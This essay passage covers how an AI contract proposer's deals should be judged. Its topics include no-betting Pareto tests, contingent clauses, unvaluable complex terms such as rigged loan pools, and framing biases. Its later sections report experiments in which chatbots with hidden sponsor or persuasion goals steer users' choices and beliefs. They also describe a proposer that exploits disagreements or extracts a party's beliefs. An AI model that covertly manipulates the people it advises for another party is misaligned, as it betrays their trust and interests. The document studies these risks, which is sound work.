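Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give a simple example. Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each expects 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 dollars from the bet, compared with 1 dollar for refusing, so the bet passes each person's check. Their expected payoffs add up to 2.67 dollars, but the bet pays out only 2.

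The same algebra describes two people with an apple and a banana each, one of whom likes apples twice as much as bananas while the other has the opposite taste. They swap, and both are better off. Neither has to be wrong about anything for that trade to work, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. (Some theorists treat probabilities as nothing more than a way to describe a person's choices. On that view, the bet is as good as the swap.)

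### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that the fruit passes and the oil bet fails. A party is involved in a deal if the deal changes its position in at least one possible outcome. The deal passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Every involved party strictly prefers the deal to its fallback on its own forecast.
2. There is a single set of probabilities p(1), …, p(n) for the n outcomes under which every involved party i gains on average:

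p(1) × [u_i(d, 1) − f_i(1)] + … + p(n) × [u_i(d, n) − f_i(n)] > 0

Here u_i(d, s) is the value of deal d to party i in outcome s, and f_i(s) is the value of that party's fallback in the same outcome. Nobody has to believe the probabilities in the second condition.

Ann gains on average only if expensive oil is more than 50% likely, and Bill only if it is less than 50% likely, so no single forecast gives both of them a gain. The same is true of any bet between people whose wealth was certain beforehand. Under any forecast they share, their average winnings add up to zero at most, so they can't all be positive. If they dislike risk, the bet is even worse for them.

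People who predict different outcomes can still make deals that pass each side's check. In another of the paper's examples, Agnes needs 1 million dollars for a business that will be worth 10 million if it succeeds. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, thinks it is 30% likely and provides the million in return for half the profit. He would gain 4.5 million or lose 1 million, so he gains on average if the chance of success is above 18%. Agnes gains at any chance above zero, so the deal works for both at any forecast above 18%. It also moves the risk from Agnes, who can't bear it, to Barry, who can.

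*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought this 90% likely and Bob 10%. The loser would pay the winner 100 dollars, and the winner would spend 50 dollars replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to make 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars, even though together they were certain to lose the 50 dollars spent on the replacement.

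Brunnermeier and colleagues call an arrangement belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable forecast, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The reasonable forecasts are the parties' own and all weighted averages of them, and the alternative can differ between forecasts. On Joe's forecast, he wins an average of 80 dollars from Bob, so Bob could instead pay him that amount and they could leave the pillow intact. On Bob's forecast, Joe could do the same for Bob, so the bet is inefficient whichever of them is right.

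The no-betting test is milder. It doesn't count the pillow bet as an improvement, but it also doesn't rank leaving the pillow alone above betting, because both men want to bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues ignore what each party wants based on his own forecast, since they assume that somebody's forecast is distorted. But their criterion doesn't rule out Ann and Bill's bet, which wastes nothing if neither minds risk. Their criterion can also be inconclusive. If Bob had thought the pillow was poisonous and that destroying it was worth 100 dollars to the public, the bet would have created value according to his forecast and wasted it according to Joe's. The no-betting test is more useful to Ana, who wants to know whether a gain depends on disagreement.

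### What the other side's yes reveals

Bruno's willingness to sign matters to Ana, even if she doesn't mind his being wrong, because it is evidence about whether she is right about the 70%. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, show why with a one-dollar bet that the first person wins if an event happens and the second wins if it doesn't. There are five possible situations, and each person knows only part of what would identify the true one.

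| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance of the event in it | First person knows it is | Second person knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3. The first person knows it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance of the event. The second knows it is 2 or 3 and calculates a one-third chance. They disagree as much as Ann and Bill do, and both want to bet.

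They would stop wanting to bet if they thought about each other's answers. In situation 5, the first person knows that the event is unlikely and refuses. Suppose the second person knows only that the situation is 4 or 5. If the first person accepts, it must be 4, where the event is 75% likely, so the second person should refuse too. The first person, knowing only that the situation is 3 or 4, can therefore infer that the second would refuse in situation 4. If the second person accepts, the situation must be 3, where each person is equally likely to win and the bet has an expected value of zero. The second person can reach the same conclusion by starting from situation 1. If they dislike risk even slightly, both will refuse.

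Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version, known as the no-trade theorem. They show that private information gives people no reason to trade if they are risk-averse, have already made every worthwhile trade on their earlier beliefs, and agree about how to interpret new evidence. Everyone must also know that the new trade is acceptable to all, know that the others know it, and so on. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) applies similar reasoning to negotiated agreements. If two people started from the same beliefs, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

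Real people bet all the time, and Gilboa and colleagues take the enormous volume of financial trading as a sign that people hold different beliefs even after seeing one another trade. The theorem still gives Ana a good reason to value the deal as if Bruno has already accepted, because her acceptance has no effect unless he accepts too. She may learn little from his acceptance of the licence as a whole, since he might want the design whatever the regulator decides, but more from any resistance to paying more at signing. If that resistance lowers her estimate below the break-even probability of 53%, she should refuse.

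### When a disagreement is worth using

Max Bazerman and James Gillespie argue for contingent contracts in "Betting on the future", a 1999 Harvard Business Review article. They say that negotiators who are confident in opposite predictions often give up on a deal when they could have made its terms depend on whose prediction turned out to be right.

Suppose a café's landlord might not renew its lease. The café is worth 200 to its owner with a renewal and 100 without. A coffee roaster could run it more cheaply, so it is worth 20 more to him in either case. The owner thinks renewal is 80% likely and won't sell for less than 180. The roaster thinks it is 40% likely and won't pay more than 160. No fixed price works, even though the café is worth more to the roaster either way.

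If the roaster pays 110 now and another 100 if the landlord renews the lease, the owner receives 210 with renewal and 110 without it. Either way, she receives 10 more than the café is worth to her, and the roaster also gains 10, so they don't need to agree on what the landlord will do.

Suppose the proposer adds a clause to Ana's licence under which Bruno pays her an extra 20 if the regulator approves and she pays him 20 if it doesn't. Ana, who puts the chance of approval at 70%, expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8. Bruno, who puts it at 40%, expects to gain 4. As with Ann and Bill's bet, the clause makes the deal more attractive to both sides, but it doesn't change the product, the work or anyone's costs.

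Bazerman and Gillespie also argue that contingent terms expose bluffing. If the café's owner demands a fixed 185 because renewal is "certain", she should prefer a contingent offer that would bring her 210 if she is right. If she still insists on 185, the roaster has reason to doubt that renewal is certain. Contingent terms can also share risk, as Agnes and Barry's deal does, and reward people for keeping their promises. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are most likely to find such terms when they thoroughly explore how to build on their differences. These are good reasons to want a contingent payment, but Ana can't tell from her own expected gain whether any of them applies.

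### Recomputing the gains under one forecast

She can find out by recalculating each side's gain using one shared forecast. For example, suppose the design is worth 150 to Bruno with approval and 60 without, he gets nothing if there is no deal, and both sides put the chance of a recall at 30%.

| Shared forecast of approval | Ana's gain from the licence | Bruno's gain from the licence | Ana's gain from the extra clause | Bruno's gain from the extra clause |
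|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 24 | −4 | 4 |
| 55% | 1 | 28.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 70% | 10 | 33 | 8 | −8 |

The licence passes the no-betting test because both sides gain from it at any shared forecast above 53%. The extra clause fails because whatever one side gains from it, the other loses. Ana has to test the clause separately, because the licence and clause together can pass even though the clause is a bet. At a shared forecast of 60%, the combined deal is still worth 8 to her and 26 to Bruno.

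Ana can't fill in Bruno's columns, but she doesn't need to when a clause only moves money between them. His gain is her loss, so if neither minds risk, she can identify the bet on her own. If one of them minds risk, she should ask whether the clause makes that person's income steadier, as insurance does.

Testing the whole licence requires knowing both parties' values, which the proposer may have learned in its interviews. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, point out that the no-betting test requires the parties' values but not their forecasts, and prove that a computer can run it quickly. When only one event matters, the parties can reveal even less. Ana tells a neutral system that she gains if the event's chance is above 53%, Bruno says that he gains at any chance, and the system checks whether the two ranges overlap. But a party that badly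 wants the deal can lie about its range. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator prescribing how banks and pension funds must value risk when they justify a trade.

The shared forecast should also be reasonable. Gilboa and colleagues admit that almost any bet would pass their test if someone added a remote outcome in which the deal brings everyone eternal bliss. Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test that requires each party to gain under every party's forecast. The licence fails this test because Ana would lose 8 if Bruno's 40% forecast were right. If he paid her 10 more at signing, both would gain under either forecast.

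If the proposer improves a draft in several rounds, Ana should test the result against her original fallback as well as the previous draft. In an example by Gayer and colleagues, two people both gain from a first change if an event is between 33% and 40% likely, and from a second change if it is between 60% and 67% likely. No forecast makes both gain from the two changes together.

### What a search for acceptance will find

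An AI proposer that looks for terms everyone will accept has a strong incentive to add bets. Suppose it maximises the Nash product, and its current draft gives Ana and Bruno margins of 22 and 10 on their own forecasts, for a product of 220. Adding the bet of 20 raises the margins to 30 and 14 and the product to 420. A bet of 60 raises the margins to 46 and 22 and the product to 1,012, but Ana would then have to return her whole first payment if the regulator refused.

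Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that this is generally true of efficient deals when each person judges them by their own forecasts. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. The deal couldn't beat an even split for both of them if they shared a forecast, because Alice would need red to be more than 67% likely and Bob would need it to be less than 33% likely. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) states that a plan is not Pareto-optimal while it leaves room for a bet that both sides want. A proposer instructed to find a Pareto-optimal plan therefore has to include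 such bets until none are left that both sides want.

Critch and Russell consider this attractive because it could give rivals a reason to share an AI system instead of racing to build their own. They add that it depends on the losers continuing to honour the contract. This is a serious condition for a treaty, because the side that loses the bet may have the most to gain by withdrawing.

A proposer with its own interests could do more harm. It could charge Ann and Bill 20 cents each to arrange their bet. Each would still expect to gain $1.13, but together they would be certain to lose 40 cents. A proposer working for Bruno could offer Ana several versions of the licence and infer from her choice how optimistic she is. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) interpret menus of contingent contracts as attempts to discover the other side's beliefs.

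The parties can remove most of the incentive by telling the proposer to use both their own forecasts and one shared forecast. Each party must still gain on its own forecast, or it won't sign. Among the drafts that meet this condition, the proposer should choose by the gains under the shared forecast, and leave out any contingent payment that neither raises those gains nor helps the parties agree. This rule would keep the café's payment on renewal, because without it there is no sale, but drop Ana's extra clause. She could still ask for the clause if she wants to bet on the regulator with her own money. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone defending that freedom, but not for a pension fund that bets its members' savings.

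## Handling terms too complex to value

Ana has to know what a clause pays in each outcome to tell whether it is only a bet. That can be hard if the draft is too long to read or its terms interact in ways a reader misses. In the worst case, a party understands every word but still can't work out what the deal pays, because no computer could finish the calculation. A lawyer with a week to spend can get through a long draft but can't do an impossible calculation, so a party should identify the difficulty before choosing a remedy.

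### Long texts and interacting terms

Most people don't read long terms. "Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?" (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Skipping the terms may be sensible for someone buying a cheap program, but with so few careful readers, they are unlikely to keep a seller's terms fair for everybody. A company signing a large contract will read more of it, though an AI proposer can write pages faster than anyone can read them. Time, money or an AI reader can at least solve the problem of length.

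Ana may also read two clauses correctly and miss how they interact. Suppose one lets Bruno deduct 10 dollars from her second payment for every unsold unit, and another lets him decide how many units to make. If he makes 2,000 more than he can sell, she loses 20,000 dollars. If someone writes the terms as formulas, a computer can run the deal through thousands of scenarios in seconds, and Ana can then look at the worst ones.

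### What complexity has cost investors

Complex terms can cost a party money even when their payoff can still be computed. European banks sell households "structured products", investments whose return follows a formula, often tied to share prices. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée analysed the formulas of about 55,000 such products, issued from 2002 to 2010, in "Catering to Investors Through Security Design" (2017). Products with a higher headline rate (the return in the best possible scenario) tended to have more complex formulas and more risk. They were also more profitable for the banks.

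In "The Dark Side of Financial Innovation" (2011), Brian Henderson and Neil Pearson compared the prices of 64 issues of a popular American investment product with values from standard option-pricing methods. Investors had paid almost 8% too much on average. On reasonable assumptions about the underlying shares, the average expected return was slightly below zero, so the typical issue was worse than a bank account, a fallback that is very easy to value. Henderson and Pearson found no tax or liquidity benefit that would explain the price.

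Research from the 1990s found that even sophisticated investment banks could easily differ by 17% in their valuations of the same product. Ana's licence is worth 90 with the recall clause, so an error of that size would be about 15, which is more than her margin of 10.

### A payoff that nobody can compute

A skilled person could at least estimate the value of each of these products. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes contracts that a buyer cannot value even with the right model and the fastest computer.

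Their simplest illustration uses factoring. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 and get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the product takes much longer. The difference grows with the number of digits. A person can make a 1,000-digit number by multiplying two large primes, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes in any plausible time.

Suppose a contract contains such a number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percentage, matches the last digit of either of the number's two prime factors. If the number were 39,888,977, the contract would pay at 3% or 9%. The seller who made the number knows which rates will pay, but the buyer has no way to find out, even though the contract takes only a minute to read.

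Nobody sells contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues show that a seller can build the same kind of obstacle into pooled loans, which banks do sell.

### Hiding bad loans in a thousand pools

A pooled security pays investors from the repayments of a large group of borrowers. Suppose a bank has 400,000 loans and sorts them into 1,000 pools of 400. Each loan has a 50% chance of default, independently of the others, and otherwise repays $1,000. Each pool backs one security, which pays $170,000 if no more than 230 of its loans default and nothing otherwise. The number of defaults in a pool averages 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so only about one security in a thousand pays nothing.

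The loans belong to 20,000 classes of 20 similar loans, such as loans to people in one area with similar credit scores. In 200 of the classes, every loan will default. Buyers know that about 1% of classes are bad, but only the bank knows which ones.

| How the bank fills the pools | Bad loans per pool | Securities that fail | Buyers' loss from the bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 4 in every pool | About 2 | About $0.2 million |
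| To its own advantage | 100 in each of 40 pools, none elsewhere | About 41 | About $6.7 million |

The bad loans do little harm if they are spread evenly, because each pool can absorb four of them. But if they are concentrated in 40 pools, nearly all of the securities backed by those pools fail. The buyers then lose more than three times the 2 million dollars by which the bad loans reduce total repayments. The bank keeps the difference, since each failed pool still collects about 150,000 dollars that is no longer owed to anyone.

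A buyer who compared every pair of pools would notice a trap this crude, because two honestly filled pools have about 8 classes in common and two rigged ones have about 55. To hide the trap, the bank needs a larger portfolio and a subtler pattern, in which no pair of pools looks odd. A buyer can then find the pattern only by looking at the right group of classes and the right group of pools together.

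A buyer with unlimited computing power could still find it by checking whether each possible group of classes turns up too often in some set of pools. The buyer wouldn't need to know which classes were bad, because chance almost never produces such a pattern. But even in the small example, the number of ways to choose 200 classes from 20,000 has 485 digits.

The portfolio can be represented as a graph, with a dot for each class, a dot for each pool, and a line wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. Honest pooling produces a random graph. The trap is a "planted dense subgraph", a group of dots that somebody has given far more lines among them than chance would produce. The buyer has to tell whether a random graph contains one. A method is fast, or "polynomial-time", if doubling the input size multiplies the running time by no more than some fixed factor. Many computer scientists believe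 that no fast method can detect a planted subgraph that is faint enough.

Ordinary risk simulations don't detect the rigging. Each run picks some classes at random to be bad and counts the failures, but it almost never picks the same set as the bank. The rigged portfolio therefore looks as safe as an honest one. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank cheated even after the securities have failed, so a right to sue would be worth little. An honest bank also has no simple way to prove that its pools aren't rigged.

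Arora and colleagues give buyers some unrealistic advantages, assuming that they know the true default rates and can see what is in every pool. The model also simplifies the loans by assuming that those in different classes default independently. The main limitation is that the results describe what happens as portfolios grow, but don't establish how large a real one would have to be. The paper therefore shows that undetectable rigging is possible, but not that any bank has done it.

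Sellers can also choose bad loans in simpler ways. A shorter article by the same team describes how, in 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against a mortgage product help select the mortgages in it. The buyers didn't know this and lost almost a billion dollars within months.

### Whether the hardness assumption still stands

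The argument fails if someone finds a fast way to detect planted dense subgraphs. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the shorter article, warned that the assumption that no such method exists might be false, and that it was less standard than P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. If P equalled NP, buyers could detect the trap quickly. But P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that the trap is hard to detect. It means only that some cases of a problem are hard, while the bank needs detection to be hard for nearly all of the random-looking portfolios it might produce.

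AI systems settled many old questions in this field in 2026, so an assumption from 2012 needs rechecking. In October, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. His index of the theoretical results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists none about planted dense subgraphs. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

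OpenAI's later disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' assumption, because they assume only that no polynomial-time method exists and the new algorithm isn't polynomial-time. The algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

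The best-studied related problem is the planted clique, where the task is to find a group whose members are all connected to one another (a clique) after someone has added it to a random network. In a network of a million people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, chance alone will produce no clique much larger than 40. An exhaustive search could find a larger one that had been added. But Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, report that no fast method is known for cliques much smaller than the square root of the network's size, which is 1,000 here. Their own algorithms find somewhat smaller cliques than earlier ones did in the same time, but still can't find cliques much smaller than the square root.

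In November 2026, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues still trusted the planted clique problem enough to base an encryption scheme partly on it, in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. They also discuss a planted-subgraph assumption very close to the one Arora and colleagues use. Nobody has proved that this assumption must hold if planted cliques are hard to find, but researchers have proved that low-degree polynomials, a broad family of algorithms, cannot break it. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) notes that limits on this family have correctly predicted where many similar problems become hard.

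The assumption had therefore not been disproved by early December 2026, but decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence for it than they were a year earlier, because AI has since solved other problems with a similar history. If it were disproved, a bank's customers would benefit because they could check the pools. They might also discover traps in securities they already owned.

### Taking away the room to hide

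The buyer doesn't have to solve the detection problem if the seller can't choose the grouping. Suppose the bank publishes its list of loans, and a public lottery then assigns them to pools. The bad loans will spread out, as in the first row of the table, and the buyers will lose about $0.2 million instead of $6.7 million. An independent firm could fill the pools instead, provided it doesn't know which classes are bad. Neither method reduces the number of bad loans, so the buyers must still allow for them in the price.

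The trap that Arora and colleagues describe requires many securities, because a bank that puts all its loans into a single pool can't choose how to group them. The 400,000 loans together will repay about 198 million dollars, give or take 0.3 million, so a single security promising 170 million is almost certain to pay in full. Arora and colleagues start from a theorem by the economist Peter DeMarzo, which shows that one pooled security protects buyers well against a seller's private knowledge.

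Gradual payments also help. In the example, a security pays everything at 230 defaults and nothing at 231, so the bank gains a lot by pushing a pool just past 230. If each security instead passed on whatever its borrowers repaid, up to 170,000 dollars, a rigged one would still pay about 150,000 dollars, and the buyers' total loss would fall to about 0.8 million dollars.

Making a seller keep some of the risk doesn't necessarily prevent the trap. Banks commonly keep the riskiest slice of a pool, which receives only what is left after the investors have been paid. But total repayments are the same however the bank fills the pools, so every dollar the investors lose goes to the bank. If the bank also had to hold a fifth of every security, it would still gain four-fifths as much from rigging them. Sharing the risk works better against a seller that exaggerates the quality of the whole portfolio,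 just as Bruno's guarantee would discourage an inflated forecast of approval.

Suppose Bruno licensed 200 of Ana's designs in bundles and offered her a bonus for each bundle that sold well, but only he knew which designs shops had already turned down. Ana would face the grouping problem, because he could spread the rejected designs so that each bundle just missed its target. She should ask for a single bonus that rises gradually with total sales, or for the designs to be assigned to bundles at random.

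### What an honest seller loses

Buyers who suspect a trap will pay less, even to sellers who haven't set one. Arora and colleagues estimate the cost for a bank that needs cash, so it values each dollar of future repayments at 90 cents. The bank knows that 10% of its classes are bad, while buyers know only that the share is between zero and 20%. If buyers knew what the bank knows, its gain from selling would be 9% of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad loans. The table shows how much of that gain the bank loses because buyers know less.

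| How the bank sells | Loss, out of a possible gain of 9 |
|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | 6.2 |
| One pooled security | 1.0 |
| Many pooled securities, if buyers can check for traps | 2.3 |
| Many pooled securities, if buyers cannot check | 8.5 |

The figures depend on illustrative guesses about how much damage a trap could do. They still give an honest proposer a good reason to keep a deal simple, since a bank whose buyers can't check its pools would do better to sell the loans without pooling them.

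### Ana's options

Suppose the proposer sends Ana a new draft that pays 60 now and replaces both the approval payment and the recall clause with a formula. The formula depends on sales in 30 countries, exchange rates and returned goods. The proposer values the formula at 45, for a total of 105, but Ana can't tell whether the 45 is right.

She can value the formula at the least it could pay. If that is zero, the draft is worth 60 to her, less than her fallback of 80, and she should refuse it. She could then ask for a guaranteed minimum of 25, which would make the draft worth at least 85 even if she never understands the formula. If the formula could also produce a charge, the guarantee has to rule that out. If Bruno firmly refused to give this guarantee, the proposer's figure would be less believable, as with the approval forecast.

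She can also ask for a simpler deal, even if it is worth less to her. Replacing the formula with a fixed payment of 30 would make the draft worth 90, which is 15 less than the proposer's figure but 10 more than her fallback. This suits a party whose deal is worth much more than her fallback. If the fixed payment were only 15, she would be better off refusing.

Standard clauses also limit what she has to work out. Courts have already interpreted many of them, and other designers can tell her how they turned out, whereas she may be the first person to read a clause that an AI system wrote for this deal. A standard form offers some protection if designers' and manufacturers' associations negotiated it, but Bruno's own form may be one that only his lawyer has read.

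### Whether simplicity throws away the gains

A party can insist on simple terms and still benefit from an AI proposer's search. A system that searches millions of combinations can find arrangements too intricate for people to think of, but a complicated search doesn't have to produce a complicated deal. The FCC's auction relied on an enormous search for channel plans, but each station owner only had to judge a price. In the web-domain experiment, GPT-4.1's proposals mostly added ordinary terms.

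Some gains require complicated terms. A shipping contract that adjusts to fuel prices in 40 ports may save both sides a lot of money compared with a fixed rate. A company that signs such contracts every month can build a model of them and learn from its mistakes, but Ana will probably sign this kind of licence only a few times in her life.

A party can estimate how much value she would give up for a simpler deal by asking the proposer for two drafts: the best one of any length, and the best one that fits on a page and contains only payments she can calculate. Suppose the long draft appears to be worth 104 to her and the short one 97. The long draft is better only if the amount by which she overrates it exceeds the amount by which she overrates the short one by less than 7. That condition is hard to meet because a long draft has more places for mistakes, and the optimizer's curse grows with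 the number of drafts searched.

She could also sign the short draft and have the proposer suggest additions one at a time, as post-settlement settlements. Each addition could expire after a year unless both sides renewed it.

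## Removing the effects of presentation

Even a one-page draft can present the same terms to Ana in several ways. The proposer can write "60 now, plus 60 on approval" or "120, less 60 if the regulator refuses". It can put the recall clause first or last, and call her outside sale "a written offer of 100" or "a sale that may collapse". These choices don't change what she would receive, so they shouldn't change her answer, but in experiments presentation often changes people's answers.

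### Gains and losses

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) explains part of this. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before. They therefore tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks to avoid losses. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at about x^0.88 and a loss of x at about −2.25 × x^0.88.

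Suppose Bruno offers Ana a single fixed payment instead of the licence's two. If she starts from nothing, she compares a certain gain with an 80% chance of gaining 100, and on this formula she accepts anything above about 78. But if she already thinks of the 100 as hers, a payment of 82 is a certain loss of 18, while the outside sale is a 20% chance of losing 100. She now holds out for about 84. The offer of 82 passes in one frame and fails in the other, although a risk-neutral Ana would draw the line at 80 in both. (The calculation ignores the way people misjudge probabilities, which would shift the figures.)

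Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman tested framing in a simulated labour negotiation in 1985. Some negotiators read instructions describing the possible results as gains, and others read instructions describing them as losses. Those with the gain frame conceded more and did better. In that negotiation, agreeing was the safe choice and holding out was the gamble. Both of Ana's options are gambles, but the licence is slightly less risky than her outside sale, so a gain frame would make her a little more likely to sign.

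### Anchors, decoys and deadlines

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. One explanation is that considering a number makes people think of reasons it might be right, and those reasons stay in mind. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had 47 estate agents inspect a house and read information packs that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. In three bargaining experiments, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found that whichever side made the first offer got the better price. If Ana first sees a draft that pays 40, a second draft that pays 75 may look generous, even though her fallback is worth 80.

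A decoy is an option that nobody is meant to choose, but that makes a similar, better option look good because the two are easy to compare. Itamar Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered 106 people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered another 115 people the same choice plus a plainly worse pen. Only 2% took the worse pen, but the share choosing the elegant one rose to 46%. An AI proposer can easily produce decoys. If it sends Ana one licence worth 78 and a near copy worth 70, she may spend her time comparing the two licences and forget that her outside sale beats both.

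A deadline leaves less time to correct a first impression. Carsten De Dreu (2003) found that negotiators under time pressure were less likely to give up the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and reached worse joint agreements. Some deadlines are real, such as the date of Bruno's trade fair. To test whether a deadline is real, Ana can ask what would change if she answered a day later.

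### Marking down a rival's offer

People also reject good offers because of who made them, a tendency known as reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a Cold War survey of American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 44% of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

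Ross and Stillinger found that people can value an offer less simply because it has been made. At the time of their study, Stanford students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The students judged two compromise plans and thought less of whichever one they had heard the university was about to adopt.

Ana should mark down only the terms whose value depends on something Bruno may know better than she does. His eagerness to make a payment depend on approval may mean he thinks approval is unlikely, so she has reason to value that payment less. Cash at signing is worth the same to her whoever suggested it. If she took 12% off the whole licence because his side wrote it, she would value it at 79 rather than 90 and refuse a deal that beats her fallback.

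### Whether an AI source helps

In the same survey, 80% of people approved of the plan when the researchers attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, which suggests that a neutral source removes most of the devaluation. Yang and Nyarko expected their AI mediator to have this advantage too. Their 87% acceptance rate fits that idea but doesn't test it, because every proposal came from the same source. A better test would be to show different people the same draft and attribute it either to the other side, to a human mediator or to an AI system.

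People may also trust an AI source too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed some of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the correct one 38%. Ana will rarely get such feedback, because signing the licence ends her outside sale. In a separate experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

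People can trust an adviser more without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to charity. People rated AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they gave £25.80 on average after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI had no instructions to push people either way, and it endorsed what they already planned in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

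Even flattering advice doesn't necessarily push people further towards what they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision and found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot drew opposing groups' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

### When the model has a hidden aim

A proposer working for Bruno would have an aim of its own. In the most informative experiment on this, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book to receive.

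| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

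The order of the books had little effect, but the chatbot's wording had a large one. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels was small enough to be chance. The chatbots succeeded most often when they added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. The wording was left to the models, so it may not have caused the success, but Ana still has good reason to be suspicious of a discouraging description of her fallback.

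These results don't show that people ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues let everyone exchange their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no reliable differences. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were no worse on average than the others, whereas a proposer working for Bruno would promote terms that suit him. The dollar offer also tested whether people valued the book they had, not whether they would have preferred the one they passed over.

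Other experiments measured opinions, or choices whose quality is hard to judge. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) recorded how 1,035 people's beliefs changed after they asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In many cases, the chatbot had a hidden incentive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. A third of the 10,101 participants read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. The effects were strongest in finance, where people who talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to change their view of an investment and to stake a small bonus on it. But the investment was fictional, so the study couldn't show that anyone lost money by following the advice.

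Both studies also suggest that looking for obvious tricks is a poor defence. Shen and colleagues found that automated ratings of manipulative language didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, the share of its public policy replies containing them rose from 8.8% to 30.3%, but in most comparisons the model became no more effective.

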